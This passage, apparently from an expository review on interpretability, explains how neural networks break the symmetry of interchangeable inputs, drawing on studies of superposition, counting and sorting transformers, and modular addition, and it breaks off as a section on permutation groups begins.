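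Liu and colleagues tested how tiny changes to the starting weights affect a network trained to add numbers modulo 59. They fixed a seed, added random noise to the weights, and trained again with their modular method. Noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ was enough to make the final network's connections from the second layer to the output quite different. But the modules mostly kept their positions, and the networks had the same general tree-like structure. Different seeds led to more varied arrangements.

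Noise of that size would not change the winner in the two-input model, where b starts ahead by 0.001. It could do so only if the two inputs were almost tied. Liu and colleagues conjecture that training has many branching points, where a small perturbation can send the network towards a different solution. The more branching points there are, the more likely it is that one involves a near tie. Their method may add more of them, because every 200 steps it swaps units in the same layer if that shortens the connections, and a minute difference in the weights can decide whether a swap happens. Ordinary training might therefore be less sensitive to small perturbations.

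Relabelling may change the order in which a computer adds numbers, which slightly affects the rounded sum. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, 2026) reports that this effect changed one performance measure by 2–4% between two types of processor. A relabelled run on real hardware may therefore drift from the exact relabelling of the original. The letters still have equal chances, provided the rounding errors favour none of them.

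### Why averaging the weights does not restore symmetry

If T_πθ is as good as θ for every π, it is natural to try the average of all these weights. The average is symmetric by construction, since relabelling only changes the order of the sum. If the loss is convex in the weights, the average is also at least as good as the original network. Convexity means that the loss at an average of several points never exceeds the average of their losses, so

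L(average of T_πθ) ≤ average of L(T_πθ) = L(θ).

In a convex problem, any asymmetric solution has a symmetric counterpart that is at least as good. If the loss is strictly convex, it has at most one minimum, and Arjevani and Field point out that this minimum must be fully symmetric, because relabelling an asymmetric minimum would yield a second one.

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so the average of two equally good solutions can have a higher loss than either. In the two-input model with c = 2, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of −0.250, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of about −0.156. Averaging the counting network over all relabellings would do more damage. Every letter would get the same embedding, the mean of the original ten, so the network would return the same answer for every ten-letter string. Averaging the outputs of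 many networks avoids this problem because the usual losses are convex in a network's outputs.

### How much symmetry the minima keep

Without convexity, a symmetric task can have asymmetric minima even when a perfect symmetric solution exists. Arjevani and Field studied a target function that takes d inputs, replaces the negative ones with zero and adds up the results. A network with d hidden ReLU units can match this function exactly with a symmetric solution that assigns one unit to each input. Although the network has enough units for every input to have its own, stochastic gradient descent sometimes settles in a worse local minimum.

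These minima keep most of the symmetry. In an example with six inputs, five play the same role in the weights and the sixth plays a different one. Arjevani and Field trained networks with 20 inputs from 100 random starts and examined the points where training stalled. At every such point, the inputs fell into at most two groups, and inputs in the same group played the same role in the weights, up to a reordering of units. The weight matrix has 400 entries, but when one group contains a single input, those entries take only five different values.

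The same patterns appeared when the inputs were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 instead of from a Gaussian. They disappeared as the range shifted towards 0 to 2, even though the inputs were still interchangeable. In networks with four to six layers, only the lower layers kept a similar structure. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) extends the analysis to networks that train both layers and again finds local minima with less symmetry than the best solution.

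Arjevani and Field could not prove why the minima stay so symmetric. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the symmetry of the loss is not enough to explain this. If we average a function with a single dip at a completely asymmetric point over all relabellings, the result is symmetric, but it has a dip at every relabelling of that point, and all of these points are asymmetric.

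*Symmetry & Critical Points* (Arjevani, 2024) offers a partial explanation by proving that the stationary points next to a symmetric one are generically less symmetric. According to *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, curves that lead away from the symmetric point may preserve much of its symmetry, and the stationary points along them inherit what is preserved. This could explain how a network singles out one input while treating the rest alike. The counting network's groups of four letters look somewhat similar, but nobody has tested whether they arise in the same way.

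### Asymmetric outputs and asymmetric mechanisms

Finite data can also break the symmetry of a network's outputs. Karim and Chlon measured this effect on an exactly symmetric task, in which the order of a list of numbers did not affect the correct answer. The answer was "yes" if the list had a median above 0, a standard deviation above 0.8 and a range above 2. They trained an ordinary network, shuffled its inputs, and measured how far its predictions differed from their average over the shuffles. On a yes-or-no question, a difference of 0.141 is a shift of about 14 percentage points in the predicted probability.

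| Inputs | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.141 | 0.059 | 0.024 |
| 16 | 0.229 | 0.163 | 0.062 |
| 32 | 0.277 | 0.224 | 0.151 |

The variation shrinks with more data and grows with more inputs, which can be arranged in far more ways. It is also associated with lower accuracy. With 8 inputs and 100,000 examples, the ordinary network answered 96.8% of cases correctly, while a network that was symmetric by construction reached 97.9% with 1,000 examples.

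This asymmetry is an error that more data can correct, because the examples show that the order of the inputs is irrelevant. Arbitrary role assignments can persist even with unlimited data. The relabelling argument applies to the exact loss, which assumes unlimited data, and Arjevani and Field's experiment also applies to this case because it used fresh random examples at every step. If a network already gives the right answer on every string, training does not correct it for having a detector for b instead of g.

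*Low-Rank Networks Recover Weight and Functional Symmetry Better* (2026) separates the two kinds of asymmetry in trained networks. It trains narrow-bottleneck networks on one example at a time, without adding the mirrored version of each example. Some networks reached a low loss with nearly symmetric outputs, while their internal partial functions remained asymmetric. In others, the internal functions also became symmetric, and first-layer units formed mirror-image pairs whose two units had matching outgoing weights.

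## How scarce capacity and the data shape the division

Chance can explain why b rather than g has its own detector in the counting network, but not why the network has two single-letter detectors and two groups of four. That division depends on the network's capacity and on what lowers the loss on its training data. The clearest evidence comes from small systems in which experimenters varied one or both.

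### Too many features for the available dimensions

Room is scarcest in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b contains one bias per feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of

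Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. If all features have the same S and the same importance, they are interchangeable.

Suppose that every importance is 1 and that only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The loss is then

(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term vanishes if Wᵢ has length 1 and the bias is zero. The second term is interference: feature i also activates the outputs of features with similar directions. Because of the ReLU, only positive products Wⱼ·Wᵢ do any harm when the biases are zero.

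A network with too few dimensions cannot treat all features alike and still tell them apart. Equal treatment requires the features' directions to have equal length and the same dot product for every pair. For n distinct directions, this takes at least n − 1 dimensions, the same limit that kept the symmetric counting design from being perfectly symmetric. Three features fit into two dimensions as an equilateral triangle, but four need three dimensions. With fewer than n − 1 dimensions, the network must either treat some pairs differently from others or give every feature the same direction.

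The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. One option is to keep one feature, drop the other and always guess the dropped feature's mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4. The other option is to represent the features as opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). A feature that is active alone is then reconstructed exactly. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, which adds 1/3 to the loss on average. Both are active with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

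Opposite directions are therefore better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05 their loss is 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for dropping a feature. At p = 1 the losses are 0.33 and 0.08, so dropping a feature is better. Elhage and colleagues compared the same designs mathematically and trained ten networks at each setting. The trained networks also switched abruptly from one solution to the other.

The division depends on how sparse the features are. When two equal features are dense, the network drops one of them at random. When they are sparse, both have the same role, because swapping them only reverses the sign of the hidden dimension.

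### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the network has more ways to share its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a geometric arrangement.

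| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Dropped feature | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. A single network can also combine several arrangements. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it, so that three features get 2/3 of a dimension each and two get 1/2. These shares are unequal even though the features are equal in the data, and there are ten ways to choose which two features form the pair.

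Four features in two dimensions can form two pairs in three ways: ab and cd, ac and bd, or ad and bc. Rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement leaves WᵀW and therefore every output unchanged, so it does not create a new arrangement.

For five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found a regular pentagon at p = 0.05. Five features can be placed on its corners in 5! = 120 ways. The pentagon's 10 rotations and reflections don't change which features are neighbours, so only 120/10 = 12 arrangements are distinct. Every feature has the same share of the space, but its interference with another feature depends on whether the two are neighbours. Its dot product is 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two features. The space can therefore be divided evenly while the role assignment, here the choice of neighbours, is still arbitrary.

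Dropping one feature and arranging the other four in two pairs gives a loss close to the pentagon's. This comparison uses the five inputs in which a single feature has the value 1, and assumes directions of length 1 and no biases. In the pentagon, each feature leaks 0.309 into two neighbours, for a total loss of 5 × 2 × 0.309² ≈ 0.95. The two pairs do not leak, but dropping a feature adds a loss of 1. Slightly negative biases suppress much of the pentagon's leakage, which lowers its loss further below that of the two pairs. If the two pairs had the lower loss instead, there would be 15 role assignments, because any of the five features could be dropped and the other four could pair up in three ways.

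Gradient descent does not reliably find the better geometry, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each two-dimensional network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. Chance can therefore affect the division as well as the assignment.

### How unequal data narrow the choice

When the features differ in the data, fewer arrangements are equally good. Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer than the others. At first the pentagon only deformed, as the other features moved into the rare feature's space. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the better solution was to drop it and arrange the other four in two pairs. The data then determine which feature is dropped, and only the choice among the three possible pairings is left to chance.

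Correlations also narrow the choice among pairings. Suppose that a and b always occur together, and so do c and d. Elhage and colleagues found that networks place features that occur together at right angles, where they cannot interfere. This rules out pairing a with b and c with d, which leaves two other pairings. If a and b never occur together, and neither do c and d, networks place a opposite b and c opposite d. This leaves only one pairing, even though all four features are equally frequent and important.

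Small differences in the data can have nearly all-or-nothing effects. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar networks on 1,000 features with different frequencies. The more frequent features tended to have longer vectors, but the lengths clustered near 0 and 1 instead of declining gradually. The number of represented features also depended on weight decay, so the division reflects the training settings as well as the data.

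### Half the inputs served, half neglected

The features in the networks above compete for storage, but features can also compete for the units that compute with them. A toy model by Braun and colleagues had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with only 50 hidden ReLU units. One obvious solution gives 50 inputs a unit each and ignores the rest. For inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, an ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, with similar error on all 100 inputs, as if it computed more functions than it had units.

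*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced this result to an accident in the labels. The correct answers contained small random amounts of other inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The network's advantage grew with the size of the mixing matrix M and disappeared without it. When the researchers trained a network on mixed labels and then switched to clean ones, its loss immediately rose to at least that of the obvious solution.

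The networks treated the inputs evenly although the task was not strictly symmetric, since M links each input to the others in its own way. When each input was active at least about 20% of the time, networks instead used one unit for each of 50 inputs and hardly responded to the other 50. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 inputs get a unit.

Squared error does not discourage a network from treating inputs this unevenly. An error of 1 on one input and 0 on another gives the same loss as an error of about 0.71 on both. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, the uneven case gives a loss of 1 and the even case only 0.5. Networks trained with this loss and clean labels handle all 100 inputs about equally, with five to seven units per input. The loss function can therefore determine whether a network shares its units among inputs or reserves them for particular ones, even when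 the inputs and the number of units stay the same.

### Two strategies for counting repeated symbols

A network with enough capacity can avoid unequal treatment. For example, the one-head network of Weiss and colleagues learned the *histogram task*, which is to report, at each position in a string, how often that position's symbol occurs in the whole string. For "abddbb" the answer is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Renaming the symbols does not change these numbers, so the task is invariant.

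*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) describes two strategies for a one-layer transformer. Let T be the number of symbols in the alphabet, d the embedding dimension and p the number of hidden units in the feed-forward layer.

*Relation-based counting* uses attention to compare symbols with each other, as the symmetric design for the counting network does. With softmax and a start marker, one hidden unit can compute the count from the attention weight on the marker, whichever symbol the network is counting.

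*Inventory-based counting* keeps a separate entry for each symbol. The network averages the embeddings of the whole string, and the residual stream adds the current symbol's embedding to that average. For each symbol, a hidden unit measures how much of that symbol the sum contains, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. In "abddbb", the average contains 1/6 of a, 3/6 of b and 2/6 of d. At a position with a d, the units for a and b compute 1/6 − 1 and 3/6 − 1, which are both negative, so ReLU outputs zero. The unit for d computes 2/6 + 1 − 1 = 2/6, and multiplying by the length of the string gives the correct count of 2.

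The strategies fit into different architectures. The sizes below are those at which Behrens and colleagues could construct an exact solution with all the symbols' embeddings at right angles to each other.

| How the network mixes tokens | Strategy | Embedding size | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with a start marker | Relation-based | d ≥ T | p ≥ 1 |
| Attention without softmax or marker | Relation-based | d ≥ T | p ≥ 1 |
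| Attention with softmax, no marker | Inventory-based | d ≥ T | p ≥ T |
| Fixed weights, the same for every string | Inventory-based | d ≥ T | p ≥ T |

A model that uses softmax attention without a marker can't do relation-based counting. Its attention weights always add up to 1, so any signal that all symbols carry has the same total whatever the count.

Behrens and colleagues trained five networks per setting on strings of ten symbols from an alphabet of 32. The results largely matched the table. Networks with a start marker came close to 100% accuracy once d exceeded 32, even with a single hidden unit. Networks with softmax but no marker did so only when both d and p exceeded 32. In one network with a marker, 45 dimensions and two hidden units, the similarities between different symbols clustered around one value, and accuracy reached 99.9%. Training can therefore find a nearly symmetric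 mechanism when the network has enough capacity.

Inventory-based counting is also symmetric, because every symbol has its own unit. Dedicated detectors favor some symbols arbitrarily only when other symbols lack them, as in the counting network. Trained inventory-based networks were less tidy than the construction, and the count for some symbols seemed to be spread over several hidden units.

### Too few dimensions for the alphabet

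When d is smaller than T, the embeddings cannot all be at right angles to each other. When d is smaller than T − 1, they cannot all have equal pairwise dot products either, for the same reason as in superposition, so some pairs of symbols must be more similar than others. Networks that used attention without softmax tended to overcount in this case, presumably because similar symbols added to each other's counts.

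Behrens and colleagues constructed a solution that gives each symbol a binary code and needs only ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2 dimensions, or 8 for 32 symbols. The choice of code for each symbol is arbitrary, and some codes overlap more than others. The unequal overlap has little effect if the softmax is sharp enough, because it then gives almost no weight to anything except an exact match, as in the symmetric counting design.

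When d was below T, learned embeddings gave better accuracy than random ones held fixed during training, so training improved on random overlaps. Results for small networks with softmax and a start marker varied widely between random initializations, so even a network with enough capacity in theory may not learn the task.

Behrens and colleagues left open which strategy networks use when they are large enough for either. If networks generally tend towards economical solutions, they should favour relation-based counting, which needs far fewer hidden units. The researchers looked for traces of both strategies in the first feed-forward matrix. Networks that could only use an inventory had 32 prominent directions, one for each symbol. Networks that could use either strategy often had one dominant direction but also a small drop after the 32nd, which may indicate a mixture.

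### Two heads that divide the numbers

Transformers trained to sort lists show a division of labour as it forms. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50, outputting one number at a time. Its query-key circuit attends from the current number to the next larger ones in the list, most strongly to the nearest in value, and its output-value circuit copies the attended number.

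Numbers are not strictly interchangeable, because swapping 7 and 30 throughout a sorted list puts it out of order. The only relabelling that preserves the order leaves every number unchanged. But each number needs much the same treatment, and the task does not determine which head should provide it. The order still restricts the possible divisions. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to divide 51 interchangeable symbols between two identical heads, but only 50 ways to cut the numbers from 0 to 50 into two unbroken ranges. The heads of the trained network handled such ranges, sometimes several each, so the arbitrary part of the division is mainly where the boundaries lie.

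Training went through three stages. In the first hundred steps or so, the network learned to sort. Both heads then copied numbers from partly overlapping ranges. Finally, the ranges separated, so that only one head copied each number. The loss on lists like those in the training data fell again during this last stage.

The size of the ranges depended on the data. Within a range, a head's attention has to decline from smaller to larger numbers so that the nearest one receives the most. The decline must be steeper when neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists are close together, and a steep decline fits more easily into a short range. Urdshals and Urdshals found that steepness multiplied by the average gap stayed roughly constant across datasets, while the ranges grew with the average gap. They did not alter the steepness directly, so the explanation rests on this correlation.

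### The local learning coefficient

Urdshals and Urdshals argue that the network splits the vocabulary because this is simpler than letting the heads overlap. Their measure of complexity is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which describes how much the weights can change without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε becomes small,

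V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(k−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and k is a positive whole number.

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight is free, so the acceptable weights form a strip 2√ε wide, and λ = 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10. So a solution with a lower LLC (λ) is simpler in the sense that more changes to its weights are harmless.

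In an exactly symmetric task, relabelling moves the region of acceptable weights elsewhere in weight space without changing its volume. All role assignments with the same division therefore have the same local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC could help explain why a network has a group of four letters, but not why a particular letter belongs to it.

In the sorting network, the LLC rose during initial learning, stayed fairly constant while the heads overlapped, and fell as they split the vocabulary. It also fell in a network trained without weight decay, although the split was weaker and noisier, so direct pressure towards small weights was not the only cause. The LLC has a strict meaning only at a minimum, which a network in training has not reached, so Urdshals and Urdshals rely on comparisons between stages rather than exact values.

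### How the gaps decide between three divisions

Vocabulary splitting was only one outcome. In *copy suppression*, one head copies numbers from the entire range while the other weakly lowers the scores of the numbers it attends to. In *one-head sorting*, one head does the work and the other almost disappears. Urdshals and Urdshals varied the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists and recorded the most common outcome. These are some of their results for lists of ten:

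| Mean gap | Variance of the gaps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy suppression |
| 2.7 | 3.9 | Vocabulary splitting |
| 5.0 | 5.9 | One-head sorting |
| 5.2 | 9.3 | Copy suppression |
| 5.2 | 10.9 | Vocabulary splitting |

When the mean gap was similar, more varied gaps shifted the outcome from one head doing the sorting to copy suppression and then to splitting. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that lists with regular gaps are easy enough for one head to sort, so weight decay shrinks the other. A weakened head can't dominate a range of its own, but it can still make small corrections everywhere. In line with this, disabling the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly.

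They classified the networks by eye, but the weaker head's share of the total weight size, which they had not consulted, also separated the three outcomes cleanly. The mean and variance of the gaps do not fully determine the outcome. Lists of 23 numbers had a mean gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.3, almost the same as the second row of the table, but led to one-head sorting. The length of the list or the detailed distribution of gaps must also matter.

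### Is splitting the simpler solution?

The fall in the LLC supports the claim that splitting is simpler than the overlapping arrangement that precedes it, but does not show that splitting is the simplest way to sort. A network with one head cannot split the work between heads, yet in 2023 Qi and Zhong trained such a network, with only about 15,000 parameters, to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 14. It sorted all 3,003 possible sets correctly. Urdshals and Urdshals also trained a one-head network, and late in training its LLC fell slightly too, so some of the fall in the two-head network may be unrelated to splitting.

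Copy suppression treats the whole range of numbers in much the same way, and its LLC was considerably lower than that of vocabulary splitting. If simplicity alone decided the outcome, splitting should have been rare. When Urdshals and Urdshals continued to train a splitting network on lists with small gaps, it switched to copy suppression, but a copy-suppressing network did not switch to splitting when they gave it the original lists. However, they measured each network's LLC on its own training data, and changing the data changes the loss around the same weights. A fair comparison would require both solutions to be at minima of the same loss.

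The heads may split partly because doing so improves accuracy. The loss fell along with the LLC, so two specialized heads may sort varied lists better than one general head and a weak supporting head. But the split favors typical lists over rare ones. The average loss was below 0.04 in the common cases and between 0.30 and 0.62 when the next number lay far away across a range boundary, which happened in less than 1% of cases.

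Splitting can also be temporary. In a network with four heads, one head took over the entire range after about 150,000 training steps, and the LLC fell slightly again. With a larger vocabulary of 202 tokens, one head also came to contribute everywhere, but the LLC did not fall.

Extra heads do not always lead to a division of labour. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers to decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, with 2s as distractions. Swapping 0 and 1 reverses the answer except in a tie, so the two symbols are nearly interchangeable. About half of the 16 heads in each network learned to solve the counting problem on their own. These heads gave roughly equal attention to 0s and 1s and very little to 2s. About 40% of the heads were hardly better than chance.

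Zsámboki and colleagues wrote down weights that solve the task with a single one-dimensional head. Training that minimal network from random starting weights did not reach this solution, while the network with 16 heads almost always reached near-perfect accuracy. A small network can therefore have a solution with even treatment that training does not reach.

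## Which frequencies and subgroups a network picks in arithmetic tasks

In addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p, the *frequencies* with which a network can represent numbers as angles are interchangeable. This symmetry is less obvious than the one in counting, where the letters themselves are interchangeable. Numbers are not interchangeable in that way, since swapping 2 and 3 throughout an addition table turns 2 + 2 = 4 into 3 + 3 = 4, which is false.

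### How multiplication permutes the frequencies

For any k from 1 to p − 1, we can rename every number a as the remainder of ka divided by p. Because p is prime, no two numbers get the same name. Sums stay correct because ka + kb = k(a + b), so the task is equivariant under p − 1 relabellings.

A network can place the number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/p, where the whole number f is the frequency. Frequencies f and p − f give mirror images of the same circle, so there are only (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. If each number a is renamed ka, its angle becomes 2πfka/p, so the circle has frequency fk as a function of the original number.

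For p = 7 there are three frequencies. Multiplying by 3 renames 2 as 6, 4 as 5 and 6 as 4, so 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 6 + 5 = 4, which is correct modulo 7. The frequencies change places as follows:

| Frequency | Order of the numbers around the circle | Frequency after multiplying by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 | 6, the mirror image of 1 |
| 3 | 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 | 9, which is 2 modulo 7 |

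A suitable k turns any frequency into any other. If the starting weights treat all numbers alike, a network that ends up with a single frequency is equally likely to have any of the three.

For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies and 3,819,816 sets of five. Multiplying by k and by −k has the same effect on the frequencies, so the 112 relabellings produce only 56 rearrangements. The symmetry therefore groups the sets into 68,211 families of 56 equivalent sets each. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} belongs with {2, 4, 6, 8, 10}, but no relabelling turns it into {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}. The choice within a family is arbitrary, like a role assignment, but the choice between families is more like a division, and some families may give a lower loss than others.

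### A calculation that works for every frequency

Suppose that a network has somehow computed the angle of a + b at frequency f. It can then give each possible answer c the logit

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c is the correct answer. Several frequencies can add up their logits. For p = 7 the totals are:

| Error of the answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
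| 0 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| ±1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| ±2 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| ±3 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to produce the right answer, but its logit is only 0.38 higher than that of the closest wrong answer. With two frequencies the gap is 1.60, and with all three it is 3.50. When the network uses all three, every wrong answer gets the same logit, and there is no arbitrary choice of frequencies.

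### Clock and Pizza

Networks differ in how they add two angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) compares two one-layer transformers that add modulo p = 59. Both place the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency f, the embedding of a is E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πf/p.

The transformer with ordinary attention uses what they call the *Clock* algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier. It multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

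cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

and likewise for the sine. Attention makes this possible because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input.

In the other transformer, Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights at a constant, so that attention could only add the embeddings together. This network uses the *Pizza* algorithm, which starts from the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle:

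(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. Absolute values suffice for this because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The resulting logit is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The first factor is that the method works poorly for numbers that are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the opposite pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce weak logits.

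Additional circles compensate for this. The Pizza network had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 (equivalent to 15). Accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle and 91.4% with three. Each main circle also had a companion with twice its frequency, which contributed

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos w(a + b − c).

This is largest when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the main circle fails. With all six circles, accuracy was 100%. Relabelling turns f and 2f into kf and 2kf, so it always preserves the doubling but not the specific numbers 17, 3 and 15.

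Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention weights mixed constant and learned values. At a fixed width, the algorithm that networks learned changed from Pizza to Clock as the learned share increased, and in wider networks this change happened at a larger share. The architecture thus strongly influences which algorithm a network learns, while the random initialization determines the frequencies.

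Of the transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, 34% of those with one layer but only 6–12% of those with two to four layers met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for circular embeddings. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

### Interchangeable addends

The two addends are interchangeable as well, since a + b = b + a. Zhong and colleagues introduced *gradient symmetricity*, which compares how the two embeddings affect a logit. If Q_abc is the logit of answer c for the inputs a and b, the measure is

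s = (1/|S|) Σ sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b),

where sim is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over a set S of 100 random triples (a, b, c). The Pizza network scored 99.37% and the Clock network 33.36%.

A network can treat both addends alike and still have a low score. In an ideal Clock with one frequency, swapping a and b leaves every logit unchanged. But the gradient for E_a points at the angle w(c − b) and the gradient for E_b at w(c − a), so their cosine similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs. A test for the swap symmetry would compare the gradient for the first addend of (a, b) with the gradient for the second addend of (b, a).

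Gradient symmetricity tests whether both embeddings have the same effect for a given input, as they must if the network only adds them. Zhong and colleagues therefore rule out the Clock when the score is high.

### The competition inside each neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Which frequency a given neuron had was arbitrary, but the network as a whole used the frequencies almost equally.

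Before training, a neuron's random weights contain all the frequencies. Each frequency has one magnitude and phase in the neuron's input weights and another in its output weights. If the input phase is φ and the output phase is ψ, the misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. A frequency's magnitudes grow at rates proportional to cos D, while D moves towards zero. The frequency that comes to dominate the neuron tends to start with a large magnitude and a small misalignment. He and colleagues prove this for small starting weights and neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU.

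Small leads matter because growth is faster than exponential. If the phases are aligned and both layers have the same magnitude α, then early in training dα/dt = α² in suitable units of time. The solution is

α(t) = α₀/(1 − α₀t).

Two frequencies that start at 0.010 and 0.011 reach 0.10 and 1.10 at t = 90, so a 10% lead grows to a factor of 11. The lead widens even without interference, unlike in the two-input model of symmetry breaking. Either frequency can still end up ahead when the two start nearly tied, which may contribute to the sensitivity to tiny starting noise that Liu and colleagues observed in modular addition.

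*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to other moduli and more general operations. Its evidence is mainly mathematical, illustrated with trained networks. For any odd modulus, the paper proves that each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies.

The network is equally likely to pick each frequency, even for moduli such as 15, because the random initialization and the loss early in training treat all frequencies alike. The task's symmetry does not explain these equal chances. Relabelling multiplies every number by some k that has no factor in common with 15, which cannot turn frequency 1 into 3 or 5.

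Other networks do prefer certain frequencies when the modulus is not prime. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks without attention). When these networks added modulo 66, every architecture favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. Such a frequency places several numbers at the same point on the circle, which may reduce errors but is not possible with a prime modulus.

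### Why many networks use only a few frequencies

If a network uses every frequency, the set it uses isn't arbitrary. Whether it does depends on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that perceptrons with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use all the frequencies, as the network of 512 neurons did. Adding another layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number. Earlier networks with trainable embeddings used between three and seven frequencies.

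McCracken and colleagues do not know why. One possibility is that a shared embedding couples the neurons. With one-hot inputs, each neuron has its own input weights, and the frequencies compete separately in each, whereas a frequency that grows in a shared embedding becomes stronger for every neuron, so a few frequencies might come to dominate the whole network.

They do show that a few are enough. Suppose that a network draws m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines as in the table for p = 7. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm if

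m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six frequencies suffice. A modulus ten times larger requires only about two more. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

Frequency sets fall into many families, and relabelling cannot turn a set from one family into a set from another. At least nine in ten random draws of six frequencies reach the required lead, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer one family. But the leads differ in size, and training could favour sets with larger ones.

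### Representations of permutations

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In the S₅ task, the network is given two rearrangements and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Renaming the five objects doesn't change the task, so the objects are interchangeable.

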